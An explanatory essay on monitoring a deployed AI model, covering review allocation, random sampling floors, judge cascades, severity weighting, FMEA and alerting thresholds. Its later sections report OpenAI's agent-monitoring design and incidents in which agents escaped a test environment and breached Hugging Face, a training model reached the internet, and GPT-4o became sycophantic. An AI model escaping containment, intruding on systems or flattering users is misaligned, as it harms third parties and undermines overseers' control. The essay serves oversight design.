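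Suppose officers see a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. A sensible plan would divide the patrols almost equally. In the model, the share of patrols going to B is certain to approach 100%. The record counts the crimes officers see, and they see more in B partly because they go there more often.

If the areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols between them settles at a random value that depends on the first few recorded crimes. If the record starts with one crime in each area, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

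The runaway can be very slow when the rates are close. If each area started with 100 recorded crimes, A's share would still be about 35% after B's record had grown a thousandfold. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more. If B's rate is twice A's and each area starts with ten recorded crimes, A's share falls to about 9% by the time B has a thousand, even though a third of the crime happens in A.

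Ensign and colleagues also simulated two parts of Oakland, using past police records and estimates of drug use. Patrols allocated in proportion to estimated drug use would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first area, but the simulated patrols ended up spending all their time there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the simulation assumed that residents report at the true rate everywhere.

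The same thing can happen to the assistant's operator. If reviewers have found most failures in health conversations, and the operator divides next month's reviews by the number of failures found, legal conversations get fewer reviews. Reviewers then find fewer failures there, which seems to justify the decision. User complaints may help, as residents' reports did, but only for failures that users notice.

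Inverse probability weighting corrects the count. Ensign and colleagues use a variant that discards a larger share of the records from the area with more patrols. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time, they keep only 10% of the crimes seen there and 90% of those seen in the other area. With this change, the simulated patrols settled close to the correct shares.

Correct weighting still can't help with a topic that nobody reviews. Suppose 2% of legal conversations contain a certain failure and reviewers read 50 legal conversations. There is a 36% chance that they find no failures. If that happens, an operator who allocates labels in proportion to estimated failure rates will give legal conversations no labels, so the estimate will stay at zero. The random floor prevents this by assigning some labels to legal conversations whatever earlier reviews found.

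### How large the random floor should be

In the running example, the floor is the 100 reviews of unflagged conversations. Every label moved from the flagged group to the floor reduces severe findings by 0.004 a day, but the operator learns more about what the judge misses and about common failures.

| Floor per day | Severe failures found per day | Average wait to find a missed one | Bound on missed ones after 30 clean days | Daily margin for unhelpful answers |
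|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Never | None | None |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1,980 days | 198 a day | 6 points |
| 100 | 1.6 | 990 days | 99 a day | 4 points |
| 250 | 1.0 | 396 days | 40 a day | 3 points |
| 400 | 0.4 | 248 days | 25 a day | 2 points |

An operator can set the floor by deciding which number of missed failures would be intolerable and how soon a clean sample should rule it out. If that number is m a day and the period is T days, the floor has to be about

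3 × 99,000 / (m × T)

reviews a day. To rule out 50 missed severe failures a day within a month, the operator needs a floor of 198. To rule out 10 a day, it would need 990, almost twice the entire budget.

Pyeon and colleagues recommend using 20% to 50% of the labels for exploration, with the lower end for weak and very local drift. In their tests with gradual drift over 3% of the inputs, 50% was often better than 20%, because early errors can occur by chance and draw labels to the wrong place. This advice is for drift that affects at least 1% of inputs. Ten random labels have about a 10% chance of landing in a region that size, but a 0.01% chance of finding the assistant's missed severe failure.

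For the assistant, a floor between 100 and 250 seems reasonable. The operator would find out within days if a common failure had doubled, and within weeks if the judge had started to miss hundreds of severe failures. A smaller floor saves few labels, while with a floor above 250 the operator loses more than half of the severe findings and still gets only a loose bound. Dividing the floor evenly among the topics, and weighting the results to match, would also ensure coverage of small topics that a purely random draw might barely sample.

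The operator can also use the floor labels in an anytime-valid test. They are a random sample of the unflagged traffic, so they avoid the bias that flagged conversations would introduce. Any data used to retrain the judge should include them too, because a judge trained only on conversations it flagged can't learn from the failures it missed.

### Cheap checks first, people last

The 400/100 split wastes most of the reviewers' time on false flags. The operator can reduce this waste by adding a slower, more accurate judge between the first judge and the reviewers. Suppose the second judge reads the 1,000 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the severe failures and dismisses 90% of the rest. About 103 conversations remain, including 3.6 severe failures. Reviewers can read all 103 and still have 397 labels for the floor. They find more than twice as many severe failures as before, and the floor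 is nearly four times as large.

Such a sequence of checks is called a cascade. It saves money because the expensive judge is used on only a small share of conversations. If the expensive judge costs 100 times as much per conversation as the cheap one, running it on 1,000 conversations costs the same as running the cheap one on all 100,000. Together, the two stages cost 2% of what it would cost to run the expensive judge on every conversation.

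Later stages cannot recover failures that an earlier stage missed. In this example, the first judge catches 80% of severe failures and the second keeps 90% of those, so 72% reach a person. The first stage should therefore flag generously, since later stages can remove false flags. The calculation assumes that the two judges' errors are independent, but failures that the first judge only narrowly flags may also be hard for the second to detect.

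In October 2026, OpenAI described a cascade of this kind for monitoring its own AI agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, the screening starts with activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to check the evidence.

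As a random floor between the system's first two stages, OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. The same rate would send the assistant's second judge 4,950 extra conversations a day. These would include the missed severe failure once in 20 days on average, compared with once in 990 days under the human floor. The second judge would still have to recognise the failure, and people would have to check a sample of the conversations that judge dismisses to find out how often it is wrong.

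OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Activity from both goes straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit attributes this choice to the sensitivity of the probes. Skipping the probes uses more computing but removes one stage at which a failure can be missed.

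### Monitoring coding agents at OpenAI

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports what OpenAI disclosed in March about an earlier version of its system for monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people.

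| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Period | Five months |
| Sessions monitored | Tens of millions |
| Traffic outside the monitoring | Less than 0.1% |
| Alerts at the highest severity | None from real use |
| Alerts at moderate severity | About 1,000 |

A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate thoroughly. Many of them came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, so the number of real problems was lower. At most one session in 10,000 led to a moderate alert.

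The absence of top-severity alerts is harder to interpret. If the monitor recognised every serious case, the rule of three would put the rate of such cases below about one in several million. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor did flag every incident that employees reported separately, but people had noticed those incidents, so they may have been easier to recognise than the rest.

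Even if human reviewers found no missed failures in 3,000 random sessions, there could still be 20,000 among 20 million sessions. A better test is to plant failures and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 59 of 59 planted failures, we can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of such failures. This result applies only to failures like the planted ones, so the quality of the test depends on how well its designers imagine what could go wrong.

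### Wider coverage after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in its incident report that its monitoring of models' reasoning had until then focused mainly on internal coding rather than research workloads. The coverage of more than 99.9% that it had reported in March was therefore a share of the coding traffic and did not include evaluations like this one. An operator who reports a coverage figure should also say which activity the total leaves out.

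After the incident, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, partly to expand the monitoring. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools. It made monitoring compulsory in reinforcement learning and in evaluations with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

The company also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a problem. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If these teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

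NDTV Profit reports that for the most advanced training runs and internal coding, the reviewing model now checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. A single turn can last a long time, so a check at the end may come too late.

Some evidence suggests that the changes work. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system raised an alert within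 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

The September case is more convincing, because OpenAI could not have adjusted the system to it beforehand. Both accounts come from the company, and without the number of false alerts, it is hard to judge how much attention responders can give each alert.

### When alarms compete for reviewers

Operators usually set the review budget for an ordinary day. Suppose a news story leads many people to ask the assistant about a drug, and the first judge flags 4,000 conversations instead of 1,000. Under the 400/100 split, a flagged conversation's chance of review falls from 40% to 10%. If the number of severe failures stays the same, reviewers find 0.4 a day instead of 1.6.

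The operator also has to update the weights, so each flagged failure now counts as 10. With the old weight of 2.5, the estimate for the flagged group would drop from 4 to 1, as though the assistant had become safer during the surge.

Reading every flagged conversation avoids this problem but can create a backlog. Suppose the cascade with about 103 flags a day produces 900 a day for three days. If the operator cancels the floor and puts all 500 daily reviews on flags, 1,200 conversations are still waiting after the three days. With 400 reviews a day for flags afterwards, clearing them takes another four days. A severe failure at the back of the queue could go unread for most of that time, so reviewers should start with the conversations that would do the most harm if the flag is right.

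Queues can become long even when reviewers have enough time on average. In a standard model with one reviewer, alerts that arrive at random and reviews that take six minutes on average, the average wait before a review begins is

6 × u / (1 − u) minutes,

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the alerts take up. The wait is six minutes at 50%, 54 minutes at 90% and almost two hours at 95%. To keep it below 30 minutes, the reviewer needs at least a sixth of the working day free. An operator who promises a fast response therefore has to pay for reviewers who sometimes have no alerts to read. They can work on the random floor in the meantime.

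If the operator has to skip some checks, it should skip them at random and record the rate, so that the remaining reviews still give a valid estimate. Software under heavy load tends to drop checks non-randomly, for example by abandoning those that take too long. That removes long conversations from the sample, and these may well contain more failures than short ones.

Floor reviews are worth keeping during a surge, even though they rarely find a severe failure. A surge is often a sign that users or the system have changed, and the judge is most likely to start missing failures when that happens. Even 50 floor reviews a day would show whether common failures have become much more frequent outside the flagged group.

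Grouping alerts with the same cause reduces the number that operators need to review. A faulty update might produce 300 flags for the same wrong answer, and reading ten of them is usually enough to identify the problem. It is still worth checking a few of the other 290, in case some were grouped by mistake.

Adding reviewers does not help if nobody follows up on alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI is now working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when the people paged do not respond. A shortage of reviewers would then stop an evaluation instead of leaving it unchecked. That is acceptable for internal tests, which can usually wait. A public assistant with a hundred flags a day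 would be offline much of the time under the same rule, unless the operator applied the rule only to the rare alerts of the highest severity.

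## Severity weights and what a weighted score can hide

When reviewers find 25 unhelpful answers and one piece of dangerous advice, the operator needs some way to compare them. One option is to give each kind of failure a severity weight and add up the results:

weighted score = sum over all kinds of failure of (severity weight × number of failures).

Suppose the assistant's operator gives minor failures a weight of 1, moderate ones 10 and severe ones 1,000. An update then halves the number of minor and moderate failures and doubles the number of severe ones.

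| Kind of failure | Weight | Per day before | Contribution | Per day after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Moderate | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Weighted score | | | 15,000 | | 15,000 |

The score stays at 15,000 although twice as many people now receive dangerous advice, so an operator who watches only the total would miss the increase.

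The weights work as exchange rates. With these numbers, the operator accepts one more dangerous answer in return for 1,000 fewer unhelpful ones. Someone who chose 1,000 because it sounded large may be unhappy with that trade. This update leaves the score unchanged at a severe weight of 1,000, but would improve it at 900 and worsen it at 1,100.

A severity weight represents how bad a single failure is. The number of failures already reflects frequency, so an operator who lowers the weight of dangerous advice because it is rare counts its rarity twice. The weight also shouldn't depend on how hard a failure is to find, because the operator already corrects for that when estimating the number of failures.

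The chance that a failure leads to harm is harder to separate from severity. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a reasoning model grades answers on a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. An answer gets the lowest grade, "negligible", if the worst possible harm is small or if harm is extremely unlikely. That makes sense for estimating expected harm, but the same grade could cover a trivial slip and a potentially deadly answer that almost nobody would act on.

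### Where the weights come from

An operator can base weights on the estimated cost of harm. Suppose one dangerous answer in 200 leads to a hospital stay costing $20,000, and an unhelpful answer wastes $0.10 of the user's time. The average costs per answer are $100 and $0.10, so a dangerous answer gets 1,000 times the weight of an unhelpful one. This method produces meaningful ratios, but it assumes that money can measure both kinds of harm and that somebody knows how often users follow bad advice. If one dangerous answer in 20 actually leads to a hospital stay, the weight should be 10,000.

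Experts can also rank failures by severity. This assumes that they can foresee the harm, and someone still has to turn the ranking into weights. *HALF* (2025), a framework for testing the fairness of language models, gives severe, moderate and mild application areas weights of 3, 2 and 1. The level depends on context, so translation counts as severe when it involves medical instructions or asylum applications.

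*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) gives mild, moderate and severe errors in medical advice weights of 1, 8 and 24. Three physicians rated each possible recommendation for a case, but the weights did not come from their ratings. The researchers tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights that could be changed slightly with hardly any effect on the ranking of AI systems. They did not estimate whether a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

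Law and regulation are a third source. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests whether voice agents change their actions when a call's sound changes but its words do not. In one scenario, a caller agrees to have a utility service disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, and the rules require the agent to put the disconnection on hold. Of the 182 scenarios with such a change, 163 are based on a written mandate, a permission or documented practice in the sector. An operator can use rules like these to identify failures it must take seriously, but not to determine how many unhelpful answers equal one wrongful disconnection. An operator who relies on them also assumes that regulators have already thought of the harms that matter.

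The choice of numbers can reverse the verdict on the same update.

| Weights (minor, moderate, severe) | Score before | Score after | Severe failures' share before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (as in *HALF*) | 6,015 | 3,030 | 0.2% |
| 1, 8, 24 (as in Wu and colleagues) | 9,120 | 4,740 | 1.3% |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 33% |
| 1, 10, 10,000 | 60,000 | 105,000 | 83% |

The first two sets of weights make the update look like a great success, but they were not designed for failures as rare as the assistant's severe ones, which occur in 0.005% of conversations. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, so a weight of 24 was enough to give those errors a real influence on the score. An operator who borrows weights from a benchmark should therefore first calculate how much each kind of failure would contribute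 to the score at the operator's own failure rates.

Wu and colleagues also found that over 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. The running example treats every unhelpful answer as minor, which fits poorly with this finding. A vague reply to someone describing a heart attack may be as harmful as bad advice, so reviewers need to consider the particular conversation as well as the type of failure when they grade severity.

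### Mistakes in grading severity

Severity grades can distinguish models that have the same error rate. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had language models grade the factual errors of 21 other models on a scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. In the upper part of the scale, the number of errors at or above a given severity fell by a factor of about 4.5 per point for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. DeepSeek's serious errors were therefore more likely to be extreme.

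Wang's preprint is better evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in severity than of how common this is. It reports that, when people graded the answers, 85 of 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different severity patterns. But people graded only 15 of the models, which form 105 pairs, and only about 35 answers from each. The figure from the automated grades, 31 pairs, is easier to reconcile with the data.

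The results also depended heavily on the scale. When Wang merged the scale's nine levels into five, the new ranking of the models by severity pattern correlated at only 0.16 with the old one. Automated judges also often graded too harshly. In a manual check, a third of the answers they had placed in the middle of the scale deserved a lower grade, compared with 14% of those that human raters had placed there.

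Small grading mistakes matter a lot when the weights are far apart. If the assistant's graders mistake one minor failure in 1,000 for a severe one, they add five false severe failures a day, which doubles the severe contribution to the score. Reviewers who read 500 conversations a day would make this mistake once every 40 days on average, as often as they find a real severe failure.

To guard against exaggerated grades, Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed, and otherwise moved it down to the next level. If three reviewers each independently recognise a severe failure 90% of the time, all three will recognise only 73% of severe failures. With the assistant's weights, a single dissenting reviewer would reduce a failure's contribution from 1,000 to 10. This strictness suits a benchmark, where noisy grades could distort the ranking, but in monitoring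 it would be safer to investigate any failure that even one reviewer considers severe and settle the grade afterwards.

### Estimating the score from 500 reviews

Even with perfect grading, an operator can't reliably estimate the weighted score from a small random sample. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, each failure found represents 200 failures. The 25 minor failures in an average day's sample add 5,000 to the estimate, and the 2.5 moderate ones add another 5,000. A single severe failure adds 200 × 1,000, or 200,000.

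The estimated score is therefore about 10,000 on most days and about 210,000 on the rare day when reviewers find a severe failure. It averages 15,000 in the long run, but on a typical day it is a third too low.

Now suppose the operator installs the update from the first table. Minor and moderate failures halve, severe failures double, and the true score stays the same. Reviewers still find no severe failure on 95% of days, and on those days the operator sees the estimated score fall by half, to about 5,000.

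Averaging over a month helps only a little. At the original rates, there is a 47% chance that the reviewers find no severe failure in 30 days, in which case the monthly average is about 10,000. Finding a severe failure in a single conversation raises the average by two-thirds, to about 16,700, and finding a second raises it to about 23,300. Severe failures cause about 99% of the variance in the estimate, and raising their weight makes the problem worse.

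Importance sampling can reduce these jumps by directing reviewers to likely severe failures. The operator should also report the score's uncertainty. After a day without a severe finding, there could still have been up to 600 severe failures by the rule of three, so the true score could be from about 10,000 to 610,000. Most of that range comes from severe failures, so the operator would learn more from a separate estimate for each kind of failure.

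*SHARP* (2026) measures social harm in language models. Three automated judges grade the answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the method summarizes the grades with statistics that emphasize the worst results instead of the average. Many small improvements then can't make up for a few terrible answers, provided the sample contains those answers. The worst 1% of the assistant's daily sample is five conversations, and on most days these would be two or three factual errors and a few unhelpful answers.

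### Rules that prevent offsetting

With a weighted score, a decrease in one kind of failure can offset an increase in another. An operator who does not want this can set separate limits, such as 6,000 minor, 600 moderate and 7 severe failures a day. The update would then fail because it causes 10 severe failures a day, however much it reduces the other kinds.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a statistical version of this rule, under which a company should release a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. Non-inferior means the data rule out a decline larger than a margin chosen in advance. A gain in a success metric can't compensate for a failed guardrail.

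Each additional guardrail makes it harder for a good change to pass. Suppose a company has ten guardrails, and a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. To raise that to 80%, it needs a 98% chance of passing each one, which takes considerably more data.

A guardrail like this may be unworkable for severe failures. To show with 95% confidence that an update causes fewer than 10 severe failures a day, the operator needs 30,000 reviews that find none, which would take 60 days of the review budget. If the true number is still 5 a day, the chance of finding none in 30,000 reviews is 22%, so the operator would usually have to reject a harmless update or keep testing it.

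The operator could instead reject an update only on significant evidence of harm. In 30,000 reviews, reviewers would find 1.5 severe failures on average at the old rate and 3 at the doubled rate. An alarm at five findings would keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it would catch a doubling only 18% of the time, so most harmful updates would pass. The previous rule would reject most harmless updates. Separate limits prevent offsetting, but the operator still needs a better way to find severe failures.

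A stricter alternative compares versions on severe failures first and uses moderate and minor ones only to break a tie. Under this rule of strict priority, no reduction in unhelpful answers could justify even one more dangerous answer a day. But with small samples, chance often decides the comparison. If reviewers use a month's review budget on each of two versions that both cause 5 severe failures a day, they will find different numbers of severe failures 63% of the time. The operator would then choose the version with fewer severe failures found, even if it gives thousands more unhelpful answers.

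Operators can also combine the two approaches. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on recommender systems. Their guardrails combine several indicators into what the paper calls "composite economic-exchange metrics", so that a small loss on one indicator does not automatically end an experiment. The guardrails block an experiment if the deterioration is severe and send it to a person for review if it is moderate. This is meant to avoid rejecting useful changes too often, but the operator still has to decide what counts as severe.

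### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers faced the same choice long before AI systems. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means existing checks are likely to miss the failure. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

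A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to catch might be rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 40. A moderate failure with ratings of 4, 5 and 5 gets 100 and ranks first. This order may be sensible if existing checks will stop nearly all the deadly failures, but the product alone does not show that the team has traded severity against the other two ratings.

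Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why the multiplication is also mathematically unsound. The ratings are ordinal, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. With severity listed first, ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product as 8, 3 and 8, which is 192. But raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second. The same objection applies to a weighted score if the weights are just ranks.

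Shebl and colleagues also compared the ratings of two hospital teams with incident reports about two antibiotics. The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7, while staff had reported no harm or minor harm. Of 22 relevant incidents, seven involved omitted doses. Neither team had listed omitted doses as a possible failure, so neither had rated their severity, and rating the listed failures more carefully would not have fixed that. The sample is small, and hospital staff don't report every incident, so the teams' ratings may be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

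In June 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group and the German automotive association VDA published a joint handbook that merged their separate manuals (AIAG, 2019). VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) lists, as one of the main changes, the replacement of the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with a table of action priorities. The table emphasizes severity most, then occurrence, then detection. Engineers use the three ratings to look up a high, medium or low priority. If the priority is high, they must make an improvement or explain in writing why existing measures are sufficient.

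Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, shows how the table separates failures with the same product.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | Low |

The last two rows show the earlier pair of failures. The moderate failure no longer ranks above the deadly one, but both get a low priority, which requires no action. Severity counts most, but a low occurrence rating and good detection can still outweigh it.

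The older method could be stricter. According to Quality Digest (2020), it placed any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 in a "legal zone" that required attention regardless of its overall score. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis* describes a similar mixed rule for managing drugs in clinical trials. The team selected every failure with the highest severity rating, then added others with high overall scores.

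Barsalou also compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated sets of ratings. A threshold of 100 for the product would require action in 5,141 cases, while the table gave 3,199 a high action priority. Of these, 249 had a product below 100. The table may reduce work while catching some severe failures that a threshold would miss. However, the simulation made every rating from 1 to 10 equally common, and the mix of ratings in practice may be very different.

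### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how a release decision can go wrong when good results outweigh a warning. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version three days later. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The update's offline evaluations and A/B tests had looked good, but some expert testers who tried the model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

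Sycophancy effectively had a weight of zero in the comparison. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no evaluation before release measured it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. The company had safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress than to block releases.

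OpenAI believes a similar problem arose in training. It trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

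OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions can be enough to block one. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.

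Separate limits on the existing metrics would not have stopped the update, because those metrics looked good. OpenAI needed a measure of sycophancy, or a rule that let the testers' doubts delay the release. The new rules provide for both, but OpenAI did not explain how strong or how widely shared testers' doubts must be to block a release. This matters because testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change in tone.

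## When to intervene at once and when to tolerate a decline

How strong a warning must be before an operator acts on it depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. The operator can pause a system that was working well, or keep running one that was doing harm. Let C be the cost of a needless pause, H the cost of ignoring a real problem, and p the probability that the problem is real. A pause then costs (1 − p)C on average, and carrying on costs pH. The pause is the better choice when

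p > C / (C + H).

If ignoring a real problem would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, the operator should pause as soon as the probability that the problem is real exceeds 1%. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%.

Even a justified pause interrupts the service, so H is the harm that the pause would prevent minus the losses from the interruption. C includes harm to users as well as lost revenue, because someone who can't ask the assistant about a drug interaction may guess wrong.

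### Why most alarms about severe failures may be false

A high H justifies action on weak evidence. Suppose severe failures jump from 5 to 50 a day about once every 400 days, and today reviewers found one among 500 random conversations. The chance of finding exactly one is 2.4% at the usual rate and 19% after a jump, so the finding raises the probability of a jump from 0.25% to about 2%. At that probability, the operator should pause the assistant if H = 99C, but keep it running and collect more labels if H = C.

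About 49 of every 50 pauses on such evidence would be needless. Pausing would still be worthwhile, because the 49 needless pauses cost 49C in total and the justified one saves 99C. An operator who judged the policy by its share of false alarms would wrongly abandon it.

The probability p also differs from a test's false-alarm rate. The betting test limits how often an alarm sounds while the system is acceptable, but the share of alarms that are real also depends on how often real problems occur.

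### Hard triggers

A hard trigger is a rule that starts an intervention when a given failure occurs, regardless of other metrics. The operator weighs the trade-offs in advance, so nobody has to argue about them during an emergency. The rule also prevents improvements in other metrics from offsetting the failure, as they can in a weighted score.

Hard triggers work best for failures that almost never happen in normal operation. The assistant gives dangerous advice five times on an ordinary day, and the cascade of two judges described earlier sends 3.6 of those cases to reviewers on average. If every confirmed case paused the assistant, it would go offline on 97% of days.

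The operator can avoid this by making the intervention narrower. After confirming a dangerous answer, the operator could block that question within the hour and keep the rest of the assistant running. Another option is to intervene when reviewers receive an unusual number of severe failures in a day. If these failures occur independently, the cascade will send reviewers ten or more in a day only about once in 250 days. If severe failures rose to 50 a day, it would send about 36, so a trigger at ten would almost certainly fire on the first day. If they only doubled, the trigger would take about five days to fire.

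### Alarm fatigue

Staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* warns that engineers cannot have perfect detection and immediate alerts without receiving an overwhelming number of messages, most of which need no action. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, describes a plausible rule that could send 144 alerts a day even though the service met its monthly target. The chapter adds that people may ignore problems when alerts continue long after the cause has gone.

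This is advice from experienced engineers, and it doesn't measure how quickly people stop responding to alerts. OpenAI missed a warning two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, which shows that people may not act on an alert, but not that earlier false alarms were the reason.

Fatigue changes the threshold. Let d be the amount by which each needless alarm reduces the chance that staff respond properly to the next real emergency. If that emergency would also cost H, a needless alarm costs C + dH, and the threshold becomes

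(C + dH) / (C + dH + H).

With H = 99C and d = 1%, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%, so pausing in the example above is about as good as not pausing. However large H is, the threshold never falls below d/(1 + d), or about 1% here. Severity alone therefore can't justify alarms on arbitrarily weak evidence if the same people have to respond to every alarm.

### Cheaper responses first

Operators can reduce the harm from false alarms by starting with a response that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. In the table below, one unit is the harm done by needlessly pausing the whole assistant, and a real problem would do 99 units of harm. Health conversations account for 30% of the assistant's value and 90% of the expected harm.

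| Response | Cost if needless | Harm prevented if the problem is real | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off health answers only | 0.3 | 89.1 | 0.34% |
| Pause the whole assistant, if that is the only option | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Extend the pause from health to everything | 0.7 | 9.9 | 6.6% |

At a probability of 2%, the operator should switch off health answers and leave the rest running. Having this less disruptive option lowers the threshold for acting and raises the threshold for a full pause, because most of the benefit no longer requires a full pause.

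The restriction need only last until there is better evidence. If severe failures really have risen to 50 a day, the cascade will have flagged about 135 conversations from the day's traffic, about 36 of them severe failures. Four reviewers could read the flagged conversations in a morning. If they found only the usual three or four severe failures, they could restore the health answers.

All these thresholds depend on guesses about harm. If H is really 9.9C, the threshold for a full pause is 9%, not 1%. The guesses are still useful, since they show which disagreements about harm would change the decision.

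### Tolerance bands and error budgets

When a needless intervention does about as much harm as a missed problem, the operator can wait to intervene until a problem is more likely than not. A tolerance band is the range within which a metric may worsen without intervention. Software companies have a well-developed version of it. They set a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget, the share of requests allowed to fail.

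In the running example, an operator who accepts a 5% rate of unhelpful answers allows 150,000 of them in 30 days. The burn rate is how fast the system uses up this allowance, relative to the pace that would make it last exactly 30 days. At twice the permitted rate, or 10,000 unhelpful answers a day, the allowance runs out in 15 days. At ten times the permitted rate, any 30-day allowance runs out in three days.

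A rule that fires whenever the error rate over ten minutes exceeds 0.1% could send 144 alerts a day, although ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the monthly error budget. Waiting until errors have lasted an hour is no better. A complete outage would use 140% of the budget before the alert fired, and five-minute outages with short breaks between them would never trigger it, even though each uses almost 12% of the budget.

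Google recommends alerts based on several burn rates. Some alerts page an engineer immediately, and others open a ticket that can wait until the next working day.

| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Alert | Equivalent rate of unhelpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page | 72% |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page | 30% |
| 10% | 1 day | 3 | Ticket | 15% |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Ticket | 5% |

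Each alert also requires the burn rate to exceed the same level over a shorter period, usually a twelfth as long. The one-hour alert then stops about five minutes after the errors stop, instead of continuing for most of an hour.

The assistant's operator can't copy these settings, as the last column shows. Pages would come only if the assistant nearly collapsed, and the three-day ticket would fire about half the time because its threshold equals the normal rate. A better ticket rule would use the reviewers' labels directly. Reviewers normally find about 75 unhelpful answers among 1,500 random conversations in three days. A ticket triggered at 100 would seldom be a false alarm and would almost certainly catch a doubling of the normal rate, though the assistant would by then have used a fifth of its monthly allowance.

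Error budgets work poorly for rare failures. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour and a target of 99.9%, where a single failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and triggers a page. The assistant's allowance for severe failures, based on the normal rate, is 150 in 30 days, but each one found in a random sample represents 200, so a single finding would push the estimate over the whole month's allowance. Google suggests that it can make sense to investigate every failed request if each one is important enough, and dangerous advice is surely important enough to investigate every time.

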